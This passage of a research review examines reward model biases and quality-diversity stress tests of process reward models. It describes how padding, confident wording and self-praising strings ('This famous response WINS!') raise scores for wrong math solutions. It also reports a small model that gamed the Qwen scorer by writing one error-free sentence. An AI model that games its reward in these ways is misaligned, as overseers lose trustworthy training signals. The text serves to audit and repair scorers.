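Christian and colleagues tried sentiment as their first axis. They took sentiment values from two expert-compiled word lists, one of which rates words from −5 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). As one would hope, positive words scored higher than negative words as answers to "the greatest thing ever".

They then fitted separate lines of score against sentiment for the positive and negative words. The slope was steeper for positive words ($t(9)=2.6$, $p<0.05$), meaning that the difference between a mildly and a very positive word affected the score more than the same difference between negative words. "The best thing ever" gave the same pattern. For "the worst thing ever", negative words scored higher and had the steeper slope, though in only half of the models.

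The second axis was how common a word is in English. Common words generally scored higher, even when the prompt asked for the "worst" thing. Because positive words also tend to be common, Christian and colleagues repeated the analysis with sentiment held constant. The table lists how many of the ten models showed each effect.

| Effect | "Greatest" | "Best" | "Worst" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steeper slope for sentiment that matches the question | 8 | 9 | 5 |
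| Common words score higher | 8 | 10 | 7 |
| Common words score higher, sentiment held constant | 5 | 2 | 8 |

Christian and colleagues compare the sentiment result to framing effects in people. In a study they cite, people chose between a holiday with strong attractions and strong drawbacks and a holiday with few of either. People tended to pick the first holiday both when asked which they would prefer and when asked which they would cancel. The question determined whether they paid more attention to the good features or the bad ones.

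The reward models' slopes could arise without a bias of this kind. "Joy" is a better answer than "nice" to a question about the greatest thing ever, while "sad" and "murder" are both wrong. So even a scorer that judged answers perfectly could have a steeper slope on the side with the plausible answers.

Christian and colleagues also suggest that annotators should perhaps not always be asked which response is better, because the question may make reward models less sensitive to differences between bad responses. The experiment did not test this, since it changed the prompt and not the annotators' instructions. The usual loss treats "A is better" and "B is worse" as the same data point, so the wording could matter only if it changed which response annotators preferred.

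The frequency result is less reliable than it first looks. Holding sentiment constant reduced the number of models showing the effect for "best" from ten to two. For "greatest", the adjusted number was five, even though the two questions are nearly the same and the models' scores for them are highly correlated. The effect is most convincing for "worst", where more models showed it after the adjustment.

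### Good answers to both questions

Many tokens score low for both the "best" and "worst" questions, and a few score high for both, including "sonder", "depends" and "impossible". If reward models simply ranked things from good to bad, the ranking for "worst" would instead be the reverse of the ranking for "best".

Write $b$ for a token's score as the best thing ever and $w$ for its score as the worst. Then

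$$b=\tfrac12(b+w)+\tfrac12(b-w).$$

The sum $b+w$ measures how acceptable the token is as an answer to either question. The difference $b-w$ measures whether it suits "best" more than "worst". The two prompts' arbitrary constants shift all the sums equally and all the differences equally, so they do not affect either ranking.

Christian and colleagues published both rankings. The top tokens by difference include "joy", "happiness" and, in some models, "pizza" and "kittens", while the bottom ones include "war", "abuse" and "cancer". Evasive answers such as "subjective", "disputed" and "depends" rank near the top by sum in many models. The bottom by sum varies more and includes code, profanity and, in several models, the names of groups of people. "Jews" has the lowest sum in the small Gemma-based model, whose bottom twenty also includes "Africans", "Asians", "Hispanics" and "gays". "Homosexual"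 has the lowest sum in the small Llama-based model, with "lesbians", "Muslims" and "Mexicans" nearby.

None of the ten lists of the twenty lowest differences includes such a group. So a very low score for "homosexuals" as the greatest thing ever doesn't by itself mean that the reward model ranks gay people as bad. The related token "homosexual" also scores very low as the worst thing ever. The published lists cover only the extremes, so smaller differences between groups could still exist.

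These low scores could still do harm, because a chatbot that learns from such a reward model may avoid mentioning the groups at all, which Christian and colleagues call linguistic erasure. The twenty lowest sums also include those for "Whites" and "Germans" in the small Gemma-based model and "Republicans" in the small Llama-based model. The penalty therefore seems to be for naming a group of people rather than only for naming minorities.

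### Comparison with human rankings

To compare the reward models with people, Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website where visitors see two items from Wikipedia, with pictures, and answer the question "Which do you rank higher?" Visitors can also add items. The site combines the answers using Elo, a rating system from chess. The data covered 1,805,124 comparisons of 7,530 items by 12,515 users.

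Many of the items are phrases, such as "Freedom of the press", so the reward models scored this fixed list instead of their vocabularies. The question became "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?"

The mean Kendall's τ was 0.29 between a model and the human ranking (range 0.22 to 0.39) and 0.55 between two models. With ties excluded, a typical model put about 64% of item pairs in the same order as the website's users, and two models agreed on about 78%, compared with the 50% expected from random orderings.

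Five of the ten models gave their highest score to "Unconditional love", but one gave it to "Sports bra" and another to *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book about mathematics, art and music. This is a concern for anyone who treats high-ranking reward models as interchangeable, although a single top item may not be typical of what a model scores highly.

Some of the largest gaps between the people and the average model were these:

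| Item | Human rank | Average model rank |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Sex | 70 | 2,023 |
| Electronics | 78 | 3,966 |
| Computer | 96 | 1,353 |
| Black people | 203 | 6,591 |

"Black people" ranked in the top 3% for the website's users and the bottom 13% for the models. This is the most troubling gap, but its cause is hard to work out. As an answer to "what is the greatest ever?", the phrase can sound like a claim that one race is superior, and a reward model might score any such claim low. Asking the same models for the worst thing, or comparing the scores of other racial groups on the list, would help show whether the penalty is for naming any race or this one in particular. Changing only the group named in otherwise identical text would be a more direct test.

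The human ranking is not a very solid reference either. The users were anonymous volunteers with no particular reason to answer truthfully. Unlike the models, they saw pictures and could ask for more context. "Which do you rank higher?" could mean more important, more impressive or more enjoyable, which might explain why "Universe" came first. Some ratings also rest on very little data. The rapper Mac Miller appeared in only six comparisons, while "Evolution" appeared in 3,195.

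The models agreed with people more on the 100 items that people ranked highest (τ = 0.19) than on the 100 they ranked lowest (0.08). For instance, people ranked "The Holocaust" last, but most models ranked it substantially higher. Christian and colleagues take this as further evidence that reward models distinguish good answers better than bad ones. But with 100 items, chance can easily move τ by 0.07, so the difference is suggestive at best.

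### Longer answers and a return to searching

For answers of more than one token, Christian and colleagues had to go back to searching. They adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, first developed to find text that makes chatbots ignore their safety training. It starts with a string such as "x x x" and uses the reward model's gradients to estimate which token swaps would raise the score. It then tries some of those swaps and repeats, keeping the number of tokens fixed. Reversing the goal finds low-scoring strings.

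They ran these searches on the small Gemma-based model. For "the greatest thing ever", one three-token search found "\*\* LOVE \*\*", with the asterisks that usually mark bold text, which scored 9.047. The same word without the asterisks scored 4.594, the highest of any single token. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 4.45-point difference means that a judge would choose the version with asterisks about 99% of the time, which seems very unlikely for human judges. The complete ranking of single tokens could not have revealed this effect, because it depends on a combination of tokens.

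Longer searches produced more text of this sort. One high-scoring answer to "What is the worst thing ever?" ends with "This famous response WINS!", much like the spy story in the QDAIF experiments that began with praise for the story. Answers that call the question subjective also scored well, as they did among single tokens. The lowest-scoring strings were mostly meaningless code. "Jews" appeared in low-scoring answers to both the "greatest" and the "worst" questions.

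These strings show that odd text can score very high, but not that such text is common. Searching for them also brings back the search error that enumeration removed. Christian and colleagues note that the highest-scoring answers to the "worst" prompt scored lower than those to the "best" prompt. Because the prompts differ, the arbitrary constants in their scores could account for the whole gap.

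### Harmlessness training or the base model

Christian and colleagues offer two explanations for their findings. The first is harmlessness training, in which annotators reject offensive or dangerous responses. If the names of minority groups appear more often in rejected responses than in chosen ones, a reward model may learn to penalise the names themselves. Some hate-speech detectors have similarly flagged harmless sentences because they contained words like "Muslim". The low sums for group names fit this explanation.

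But no one counted how often these names appeared in chosen and rejected responses, or retrained a model with the imbalance removed. Christian and colleagues also used the idea to explain why the two small models' rankings differ. They suggested that the words for violence at the bottom of one ranking reflect a harmlessness objective and the code at the bottom of the other reflects a helpfulness objective. That explanation now looks doubtful because, according to a follow-up by several of the same researchers, the developer trained both models on the same preference data. A difference in what annotators rejected is therefore probably not why the rankings differ.

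The second explanation is that some of the base model's habits survive the preference training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), the follow-up paper, tested this much more thoroughly, using the same ten models and 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. The words came from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure two broad kinds of value. "Agency" covers individual goals, with words such as "success" and "freedom", while "communion" covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "family".

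For the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For the negative questions, both differences reversed. The effects were medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations) and describe only how the two groups compare with each other. On average, the Llama-based models' ten highest-scoring tokens still included more communion words (3.7) than agency words (2.3), while the Gemma-based models' top ten included five communion words and no agency words.

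The reversal makes this a finding about values. Results from a second dictionary, of moral terms, did not reverse. The Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher than the Gemma-based models did for both the best thing and the worst thing, which could simply mean that they score those words higher as answers to any question.

The base models had the same split before any reward training. Llama 3.2 gave relatively high probabilities to agency words as the best thing and Gemma 2 gave them to communion words, both in the versions trained to follow instructions and in the original versions. To find the largest differences between the two language models, Christian and colleagues treated one as if it were the result of training the other with a reward. Under the usual theory, the reward that would turn model $\pi_1$ into model $\pi_2$ is

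$$r(x,y)=c(x)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)},$$

where $\beta$ sets the scale and $c(x)$ is again an arbitrary constant for each prompt.

This formula, used directly, gives extreme scores to tokens that neither model would ever write. A token with a probability of one in a trillion under one model and one in a billion under the other has a log ratio of 6.9, while a token whose probability rises from 10% to 40% has a log ratio of only 1.4. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models, which reduces the first token's score almost to zero and the second's to 0.35. Among about 85,500 shared tokens, "Freedom" had the highest score in the direction from Gemma to Llama, and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a marker for bold text. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with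 a Llama 3 model.

The strongest evidence comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves. They used one Gemma and one Llama base model, with the same preference data and settings. On a set of about 77,000 preferences, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. With other data, removing most of the gap took about 100,000 preferences. A third base model, Qwen 2.5, leaned even more strongly towards communion than Gemma, and its gap with Llama remained even with the most data.

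Only the base model changed, so it must have caused the difference. It is less certain which aspect of the base model was responsible, because Gemma and Llama differ in size, design, vocabulary and instruction training as well as in the text they learned from. The split in the original versions suggests that the text was responsible. The training also adjusted only a small set of added weights, which may preserve more of the base model than full retraining would.

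The follow-up found traces of base models' probabilities in reward scores. Those probabilities depend heavily on how common words are, which makes it more plausible that common words score higher because of the base model. This is still a guess, because the follow-up did not test word frequency.

The two small models whose top-scoring words were "love" and "freedom" may also exaggerate the effect of the base model. They belong to the GRM series, whose training includes a term that deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text. In the follow-up's comparison, GRM models still had a large gap between agency and communion after training on more than 630,000 preferences.

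## Edited mathematics solutions scored by process reward models

In most of the cases so far, only people could judge whether a high-scoring item was any good. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, so a researcher can deliberately make a correct solution wrong and see whether its score goes up. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, preprint, August 2026) uses MAP-Elites to map which kinds of damaging edit raise a solution's score, and by how much.

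The scorers are process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. They are trained to predict whether steps are correct, not which responses people prefer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the steps were labelled for the main scorer, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. A language model tried eight times to finish the problem from each step, and the step counted as wrong if no attempt reached the right answer. Another language model checked the steps directly. Training used only the solutions for which the two methods agreed on where the error was. The model gives each step a number between 0 and 1, roughly the probability that the step is correct, so its scores have no arbitrary zero point.

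Comparing whole solutions requires combining the step scores into a single number. Shihab and Afrin tried the mean and the minimum. Zhang and colleagues multiply the step scores, and they consider the product or the minimum suitable for scorers trained on human or model judgements of each step. They do not recommend the mean. A weakness that appears only under the mean is therefore partly due to how the step scores are combined.

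### Mapping edits instead of texts

Each attack takes a correct solution $x$ and edits it to produce $x'$. If $S$ is the combined score, the exploit gain is

$$\ell(x,x')=\begin{cases}\max\big(0,\;S(x')-S(x)\big) & \text{if } x \text{ is correct and } x' \text{ is wrong}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the correct solution scores 0.62 and the wrong version scores 0.70, the gain is 0.08. If the wrong version scores lower, the gain is 0. Any edit with a gain above 0 counts as an exploit. Because no score can exceed 1, the gain can't exceed $1-S(x)$.

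The search tries to raise this gain. One axis of the map is the kind of edit:

| Kind of edit | What it does | What its size measures |
|---|---|---|
| Confident conclusion | gives a wrong answer and asserts it confidently | amount of concluding text |
| Verification padding | surrounds a wrong answer with lines that claim to check or restate it | number of added checks |
| Authoritative wrapper | puts a wrong answer in formal mathematical language | density of that language |
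| Nearby overwrite | changes the final number to a nearby wrong one | distance from the right number |
| Repeated assertion | repeats a wrong answer several times | number of repetitions |

The other axis is the size of the edit, in five levels, so the map has 25 cells. Each cell describes a change to a text, whereas the cells in earlier sections described the text itself. Because the original and edited solutions answer the same problem, using this design with an ordinary reward model would cancel the arbitrary constant in its scores.

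The correct solutions came from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. For each solution, the search began with one edit of each kind, then made 40 more using the usual MAP-Elites loop. Each step of the loop changed either the kind of edit or its size by one level. A program confirmed that the original answer was right and the new one wrong. Each cell of the final map shows the largest gain that any problem produced there.

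### Forty-four exploits under the mean and one under the minimum

The main run sampled 120 solutions, of which 107 passed the answer check. When Shihab and Afrin averaged the step scores, the search found 44 exploits in 10 of the 25 cells. The average rise was 0.087 and the largest was 0.294. When they took the minimum instead, the search found one exploit. A first run with 67 solutions found 16 exploits using the mean and none using the minimum.

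The 44 exploits came from 4,815 edits, so over 99% of the edits failed to raise the score. The exploits came from only 18 of the 107 problems, and many raised the score only slightly. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Largest gain found for the problem | Problems (of 107) |
|---|---|
| above 0 | 18 |
| above 0.01 | 16 |
| above 0.02 | 15 |
| above 0.05 | 9 |
| above 0.1 | 4 |
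| above 0.2 | 3 |

The worst case on the map is a gain of 0.294. Scores cannot exceed 1, so the scorer must already have underrated the correct solution, giving it 0.706 or less.

Harder problems, from MATH-500, gave a similar result under the mean, with 41 exploits from 82 solutions and a largest gain of 0.232. The minimum did less well than on the easier problems. It still allowed 19 exploits, though the largest gain was only 0.020.

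### The arithmetic of padding

The contrast between the mean and the minimum follows from how the two rules treat extra steps. Take a solution with $k$ steps and a mean score of $\bar r$, and append $m$ steps with a mean score of $\bar u$. The scorer reads each step together with only the text before it, so the original scores stay the same. The mean changes by

$$\frac{k\bar r+m\bar u}{k+m}-\bar r=\frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar u-\bar r).$$

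Padding therefore raises the mean whenever the added steps score better than the original average. It can't raise the minimum, which changes only if an added step scores below it.

Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, for a mean of 0.6, and someone appends four steps that each score 0.9. The same additions have very different effects under different rules:

| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
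| Mean | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Product | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Last step | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Sum | 2.40 | 6.00 |

Adding steps can't raise the product either, because each added factor is at most 1. Summing the scores gives the strongest incentive to pad, since every extra step with a positive score raises the total.

A real exploit also has to make the answer wrong, which normally lowers the score of at least one step. If that step loses $d$ points, the mean changes by

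$$\frac{m(\bar u-\bar r)-d}{k+m}.$$

With the same four steps and $d=0.5$, adding one step that scores 0.9 lowers the mean from 0.60 to 0.56, but adding four such steps raises it to 0.69. If the original steps had averaged 0.95, adding any number of steps that score 0.9 would not have raised the mean, which is probably why most of the 107 problems yielded no exploit.

The training data is one likely reason why lines that "check" a wrong answer score well. Zhang and colleagues removed every step after the first error because they thought the correctness of those steps no longer mattered. The scorer therefore had no labelled examples of sensible-looking steps that follow a mistake, and verification padding consists of such steps.

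The minimum has the opposite weakness, because deleting steps can raise it but never lower it, as long as the remaining scores don't change. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) reports roughly this behaviour in a small language model trained to raise the minimum score from the same Qwen scorer. The model learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step", which contains no error, and it got nearly perfect scores without solving anything. A survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), cites reports that some models that learn from such scores add many correct but unnecessary steps, while others write hardly any.

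### From deception to padding

Most of the elites in the first run combined a wrong answer with fluent lines presented as verification. Shihab and Afrin at first took this to mean that deception was necessary, that is, that the false reassurance had produced the high scores. But these edits also made the solutions longer, and the map couldn't separate deception from length because both occurred in the same cells.

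They therefore ran the search again with five edits that contained no deceptive argument. Three damaged the solution by adding a constant to an intermediate number, dropping a step or swapping the numbers in a calculation. The other two added meaningless filler or restated the goal. All five also added 2 to the last number in the solution to make the answer wrong.

When step scores were averaged, this search found 47 exploits, about as many as the deceptive edits had produced. All of them came from the two kinds of padding. Harmless extra steps were enough to dilute the low scores, so no deceptive content was needed.

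The control is convincing on that point, but it compares only the number of exploits. Persuasive wording could still increase the gains by raising the scores of the added steps. The control also does not show that damage without padding is always safe. Dropping a low-scoring step can in principle raise both the mean and the minimum score, although it produced no exploits here.

Padding may not account for every exploit in the main run. Each kind of edit has only five cells, so the ten cells with exploits must include at least two kinds. But confident conclusions and repeated assertions can also add text, so they may work the same way as padding.

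### Padding that leaves the answer alone

In an earlier study, *EST-PRM*, the same two researchers and two colleagues (Shihab, Afrin et al., 2026) tested edits that should not affect correctness. They took 4,687 solutions, about half of them containing a planted error, and applied three kinds of edit that kept the final answer. They inserted restatements of earlier steps, reordered steps that did not depend on each other, or added words such as "clearly" and "by definition". They averaged the step scores for all five scorers.

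The table shows how often each edit raised a solution's score by more than 10% of its original value. The first column of figures gives the correlation between the scores and correctness before any edit.

| Scorer | Correlation with correctness | Added steps | Reordered steps | Confident words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | 47.6% | 21.5% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 0.395 | 38.8% | 15.1% | 8.1% |
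| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 22.4% | 32.8% | 6.5% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 0.412 | 11.8% | 30.2% | 9.5% |
| RLHFlow-PRM | 0.100 | 1.9% | 1.4% | 2.8% |

The Qwen scorer was again vulnerable to added steps, and Shihab and colleagues derive the same formula to explain it. The rate of 47.6% is much higher than the 18 problems in 107 on the edit map, for at least two reasons. These edits did not have to introduce an error, so there was no drop in score to offset. The 10% threshold is also relative, so a solution that scored 0.20 only has to rise above 0.22 to count. The solutions with planted errors presumably included many with low scores.

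The wording of the padding may matter for some scorers. With Math-Shepherd, restatements reduced the correlation with correctness by 0.128, while neutral filler reduced it by 0.012. With the Qwen scorer, however, meaningless filler was one of the two edits that produced exploits in the control search. The two experiments used different scorers and different measures, so their results only hint at an effect of wording and do not contradict each other.

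### Visited, exploited and repaired cells

The figure of ten cells in 25 is a kind of coverage, but it doesn't have the meaning that coverage had in earlier sections. Shihab and Afrin distinguish three kinds:

- Visitation coverage is the share of cells where the search tested at least one valid edit.
- Exploit coverage is the share where it found an edit that made the answer wrong and raised the score. This was 40% in the main run.
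- Robustness coverage is the share where someone has shown, after repairing the scorer, that no edit in the cell can gain more than a stated amount.

High exploit coverage is evidence of a flawed scorer, but low exploit coverage could mean either a sound scorer or a weak search. Robustness coverage is much harder to establish, because an elite gives only a lower bound for its cell and a search that finds nothing doesn't give an upper bound. So none of the experiments on real scorers shows that any cell is repaired.

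Suppose nevertheless that someone could prove that a fraction $\rho$ of the cells have no gain above $\varepsilon$. Let $U$ be the largest gain left in the other cells, including any increase that the repair itself causes there. Then

$$\text{average over cells}\le\rho\,\varepsilon+(1-\rho)\,U,\qquad \text{largest gain}\le\max(\varepsilon,U),$$

where the average is of the largest gains in the individual cells, and at most a fraction $1-\rho$ of the cells can have a gain above $\varepsilon$. With 20 of 25 cells held to 0.02 and a possible gain of 0.3 in the rest, the average is at most 0.076 and at most 20% of the cells exceed 0.02. But the worst case is still 0.3. The average also counts every cell equally, which could be misleading if real attacks concentrate in a few of them.

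A repair can cover 96% of the cells without reducing the worst-case danger. If all 25 cells allow a gain of 0.3 and the repair fixes 24 of them, coverage is 96%, but the worst case is still a gain of 0.3.

Shihab and Afrin illustrate this with an artificial map of 576 cells. They gave each cell a known severity, made from a few smooth peaks plus a little noise, and scaled the values so that the worst was 1. They ran MAP-Elites on the map and, after various numbers of evaluations, set the severity of every cell it had found to 0.0167 to simulate a perfect repair.

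| Evaluations | Cells found and repaired | Worst remaining severity |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 29% | 1.000 |
| 500 | 55% | 0.954 |
| 1,000 | 82% | 0.954 |
| 2,000 | 96% | 0.616 |
| 4,000 | 99.8% | 0.149 |
| 8,000 | 100% | 0.017 |

At 96% coverage, the worst remaining severity was 0.616, whereas the tempting rule would have predicted about 0.06. Between 55% and 82% coverage, the search found over 150 more cells, but the worst remaining severity did not fall. This demonstrates the arithmetic but does not show whether training can repair a real scorer. It is also easier than a real case, because each artificial cell has a single severity that one visit reveals, while a real cell contains many possible edits.

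A worst-case guarantee requires knowing how similar the untested attacks are to the tested ones. If the gain changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between attacks, and every possible attack lies within distance $r$ of a tested one with a gain of at most $\varepsilon$, then no attack can gain more than $\varepsilon+Lr$. Shihab and Afrin applied this formula to the Qwen map, with $L=0.46$ and $\varepsilon=0.02$. The bound was 0.48 whether they counted 5, 10, 15 or 20 cells as tested, because at least one kind of edit was still a full unit away from every tested cell. This bound is looser than the 0.294 already observed before any repair. With all 25 cells tested, the formula gave 0.02.

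Even the 0.02 isn't a guarantee, as the paper makes clear. $L$ is the largest ratio observed, so its true value could be higher. The distances are also measured between cells, while a guarantee would need distances between complete attacks, including the problem and the exact wording. Nobody has a good way to measure those, so the worst case for free text remains unknown no matter how much of the map is filled.

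### Random search did as well as MAP-Elites

Shihab and Afrin gave three other search methods the same 45 evaluations per problem. Random search made edits without using earlier results, exhaustive search stepped through every cell, and single-objective search looked only for the highest gain. The last two columns come from the 54 problems held back to test the repair.

| Method | Cells with an exploit, main comparison | Cells with an exploit, 54 problems | Mean of each problem's best gain, 54 problems |
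|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 40% | 40% | 0.021 |
| Random | 48% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Exhaustive | 48% | 48% | 0.024 |
| Single-objective | 12% | 18% | 0.009 |

MAP-Elites beat the search that only pursued a high gain, but random search matched or beat MAP-Elites, and exhaustive search did best. This is unsurprising on such a small map. With 45 evaluations and 25 cells, an exhaustive search can test every cell and have 20 evaluations left. MAP-Elites kept returning to cells it had already visited, and in the first run it reached an average of only 18 cells per solution. Mouret and Clune also considered the algorithm unnecessary when the map is small enough to search cell by cell.

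The result means that the findings about padding don't depend on MAP-Elites in particular. Shihab and Afrin accept this and claim only that an archive sorted by kind of edit is useful for an audit. An exhaustive search of the same grid would also produce such an archive. We can't infer from the result what would happen if a language model wrote the edits freely, because there would then be far too many to list.

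### A second scorer and a broken one

The second scorer came from a project called RLHFlow. After each step, the program prompted it with "Is this step correct?" and compared the probabilities of a plus sign and a minus sign as the next token. The same search found 645 exploits under the mean, with at least one in each of the 25 cells, and 675 under the minimum. The largest gain under the mean was 0.005, so a threshold of 0.01 would remove all 645 of those exploits, although this scorer looks far worse than Qwen's by exploit count and coverage.

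It would also be wrong to call the RLHFlow scorer robust. In the study by Shihab and colleagues, its scores had a correlation of only 0.100 with correctness, which left little correlation for an attack to reduce. Zhang and colleagues also tested two RLHFlow models on finding the first wrong step in a solution. On a combined measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100, they scored 28.4 and 26.6, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 73.5. A scorer that barely reacts to errors may barely react to anything else, in which case small exploit gains would not be evidence of robustness.

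Shihab and Afrin also checked whether exploits against one scorer worked on the other. All of the Qwen exploits raised RLHFlow's score, and 93% of the RLHFlow exploits raised Qwen's. The test counted any rise above zero, so the Qwen exploits may have raised RLHFlow's score only slightly. The 93% figure is hard to reconcile with the main run. If it covers all 645 RLHFlow exploits, about 600 of them raised Qwen's score, yet a search aimed at Qwen, with the same kinds of edit and the same budget, found only 44. Until someone explains that difference, the transfer figures are weak evidence of a shared vulnerability.

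The program failed to read the output of a third scorer, from Skywork, and recorded zero for every step. The results therefore showed no exploits, no exploit coverage and no transferred attacks. Shihab and Afrin noticed the failure and excluded these results. Shihab and colleagues had previously obtained ordinary scores with a reader made for this scorer, and reordering the steps raised 30.2% of those scores by more than a tenth.

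A cell can therefore also be empty because the measurement failed, a third cause besides the two that Mouret and Clune give. This fault was easy to spot because every score was identical. Score-reading code that picked up the wrong token might return plausible numbers that vary from step to step, and the map would then look normal. Comparing the output with a few published reference scores before the search starts would catch both faults.

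### Repairing the scorer

The exploits can also serve as training data. The repair adjusted a small set of added weights to lower

$$\mathcal L_{\text{clean}}+\frac{\lambda}{|A|}\sum_{(x,x')\in A}\max\big(0,\;S(x')-S(x)+\delta\big),$$

where $A$ is the set of exploits, $\delta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.5$. The sum penalises the scorer unless each correct solution beats its damaged version by at least 0.1. The first term discourages changes to the scores of unedited solutions.

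After an early version of the repair, which lacked the margin and the first term, a new search found one exploit where there had been 44, and the largest gain fell from 0.294 to 0.0012. But the comparison did not use the same problems before and after. For a stricter test, Shihab and Afrin fixed the main measures in advance. They collected exploits from 53 problems, trained on those, and attacked the other 54 problems before and after the repair.

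They also repeated the repair with attacks from other sources. The table gives the range over repeated training runs. "Ranking" is the probability that a correct solution scores higher than a corrupted one. "Score error" is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the score and the truth (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), so lower is better.

| Source of training attacks | Problems with an exploit (of 54) | Mean gain | Ranking | Score error |
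|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 8 | 0.021 | 0.884 | 0.342 |
| MAP-Elites | 2–4 | 0.006–0.009 | 0.915–0.935 | 0.365–0.385 |
| Random search | 2 | 0.004–0.005 | 0.937–0.938 | 0.390–0.392 |
| Exhaustive search | 2 | 0.004–0.005 | 0.938–0.939 | 0.391–0.392 |
| Strongest attacks only | 2 | 0.005 | 0.941–0.949 | 0.393–0.402 |
| Unedited solutions only | 8 | 0.021 | 0.884 | 0.342 |

Training on attacks clearly helped, while training on unedited solutions changed nothing. Attacks from MAP-Elites worked no better than the others, even though that condition used 20 training pairs and the other three used 13. The repair was less complete than it had appeared in the early version. The largest gain fell from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212, so about 60% of it remained.

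The score error rose because the repair increased the scores of correct and corrupted solutions alike. Padding raises a solution's score only when the added steps score higher than the original average, so increasing the scores of correct solutions would shrink the gain from padding even if the scorer learned nothing about it. The better ranking suggests that the scorer did learn something useful. Comparing the scores of the padding steps before and after the repair would show how much of the improvement came from recognising them.

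The repair's effect on other attacks is mostly unknown. An attempt to leave verification padding out of training and then test on it failed because all 20 exploits from the first 53 problems were of that kind, which left nothing to train on. New wordings of the edits produced exploits on under 4% of problems even before the repair, so there was little room for improvement. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proposes training a second model to turn correct steps into wrong ones that the scorer still accepts, while the scorer learns to catch them. Unlike the fixed edits on the 25-cell map, these attacks can change as the scorer improves.

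## What the score in a cell can and cannot show

An elite's score depends on how the scorer treats a typical response in that cell, how many responses the search tried there, and how widely their scores vary. So even when every score on an elite map is accurate, a higher score in one cell than in another does not show that the scorer favours the first kind of response.

### The best of ten and the best of a thousand

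Suppose the scores in cells A and B are normally distributed with means of 0 and 1, and both have a standard deviation of 1. B then scores one point higher on the average map. Now suppose a search tries 1,000 responses in A and only 10 in B. The expected best score is about 3.24 in A and 2.54 in B, so A scores higher on the elite map.

| Tries in A | Tries in B | Standard deviation in A | Expected best in A | Expected best in B |
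|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 3.24 | 2.54 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 2.51 | 3.51 |
| 100 | 100 | 2 | 5.02 | 3.51 |

With 100 tries in each cell, the elites are in the same order as the averages, but equal effort doesn't always put them in that order. In the last row, the scores in A have a standard deviation of 2, and A's expected best is again higher by a wide margin, although a typical response in B still scores a point higher than a typical response in A. A's expected best is higher from the fourth try onwards.

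Extra tries raise the expected best score a lot at first and then only a little. The expected best of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. For very large $n$ it approaches $\sqrt{2\ln n}$, but at 1,000 draws that formula gives 3.72, which is too high. If A and B have equal standard deviations, A would need about 110 tries to match ten tries in B.

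MAP-Elites can easily give some cells more tries than others, because it selects which elite to alter but not where the altered copy will land. In an experiment with small neural networks, Mouret and Clune found that most elites came from parents in nearby cells, and none of the elites they checked had a parent more than halfway across the map. A cell surrounded by filled cells will therefore tend to get many tries, while a cell in a corner may get very few.

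If the responses in a cell are independent samples, there is a simple correction, which is to compare all cells at the same $n$. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use an estimator that averages over every possible subset of size $n$. Applied to the best score in a cell with $N$ scores in ascending order, $s_{(1)}\le\dots\le s_{(N)}$, it is

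$$\widehat M_n=\sum_{i=n}^{N}\frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\,s_{(i)}.$$

If four responses score 0, 1, 2 and 5, the best scores in the six possible pairs are 1, 2, 5, 2, 5 and 5, so the estimate for $n=2$ is their mean, 3.33.

The estimator doesn't work for responses from a search, since each one is a copy of an earlier high scorer. Instead, the researcher has to repeat the whole search and see how much each cell's elite changes. A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, which makes ratios of its scores meaningless, so it is better to subtract each elite's score from the best score any run found in its cell than to divide the two as Mouret and Clune do.

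### Empty cells

In basic MAP-Elites, low scores can't directly cause a cell to be empty, because the algorithm keeps the first response that lands in an empty cell, however low its score. The scorer can only affect which cells stay empty indirectly, by determining which elites remain available as parents.

The more likely cause of an empty cell is usually that the generator seldom or never writes that kind of response. If it does so with probability $q$ on each independent try, the chance that the cell is still empty after $n$ tries is $(1-q)^n$. When $q$ is one in a thousand, the cell has about a 37% chance of being empty after 1,000 tries, and the researcher needs about 3,000 tries to be 95% sure of seeing one such response. So from a cell that is still empty after 3,000 tries, the researcher can conclude only that this generator produces such responses less than about once in a thousand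 tries.

An obvious check is to write a few responses for the cell by hand, or ask a model for them directly (as with the limericks that QDAIF missed), and score them. But filling a cell doesn't bound the scores that other responses in it could get, for the reasons already discussed for the edited mathematics solutions.

### Length, detail and coarse cells

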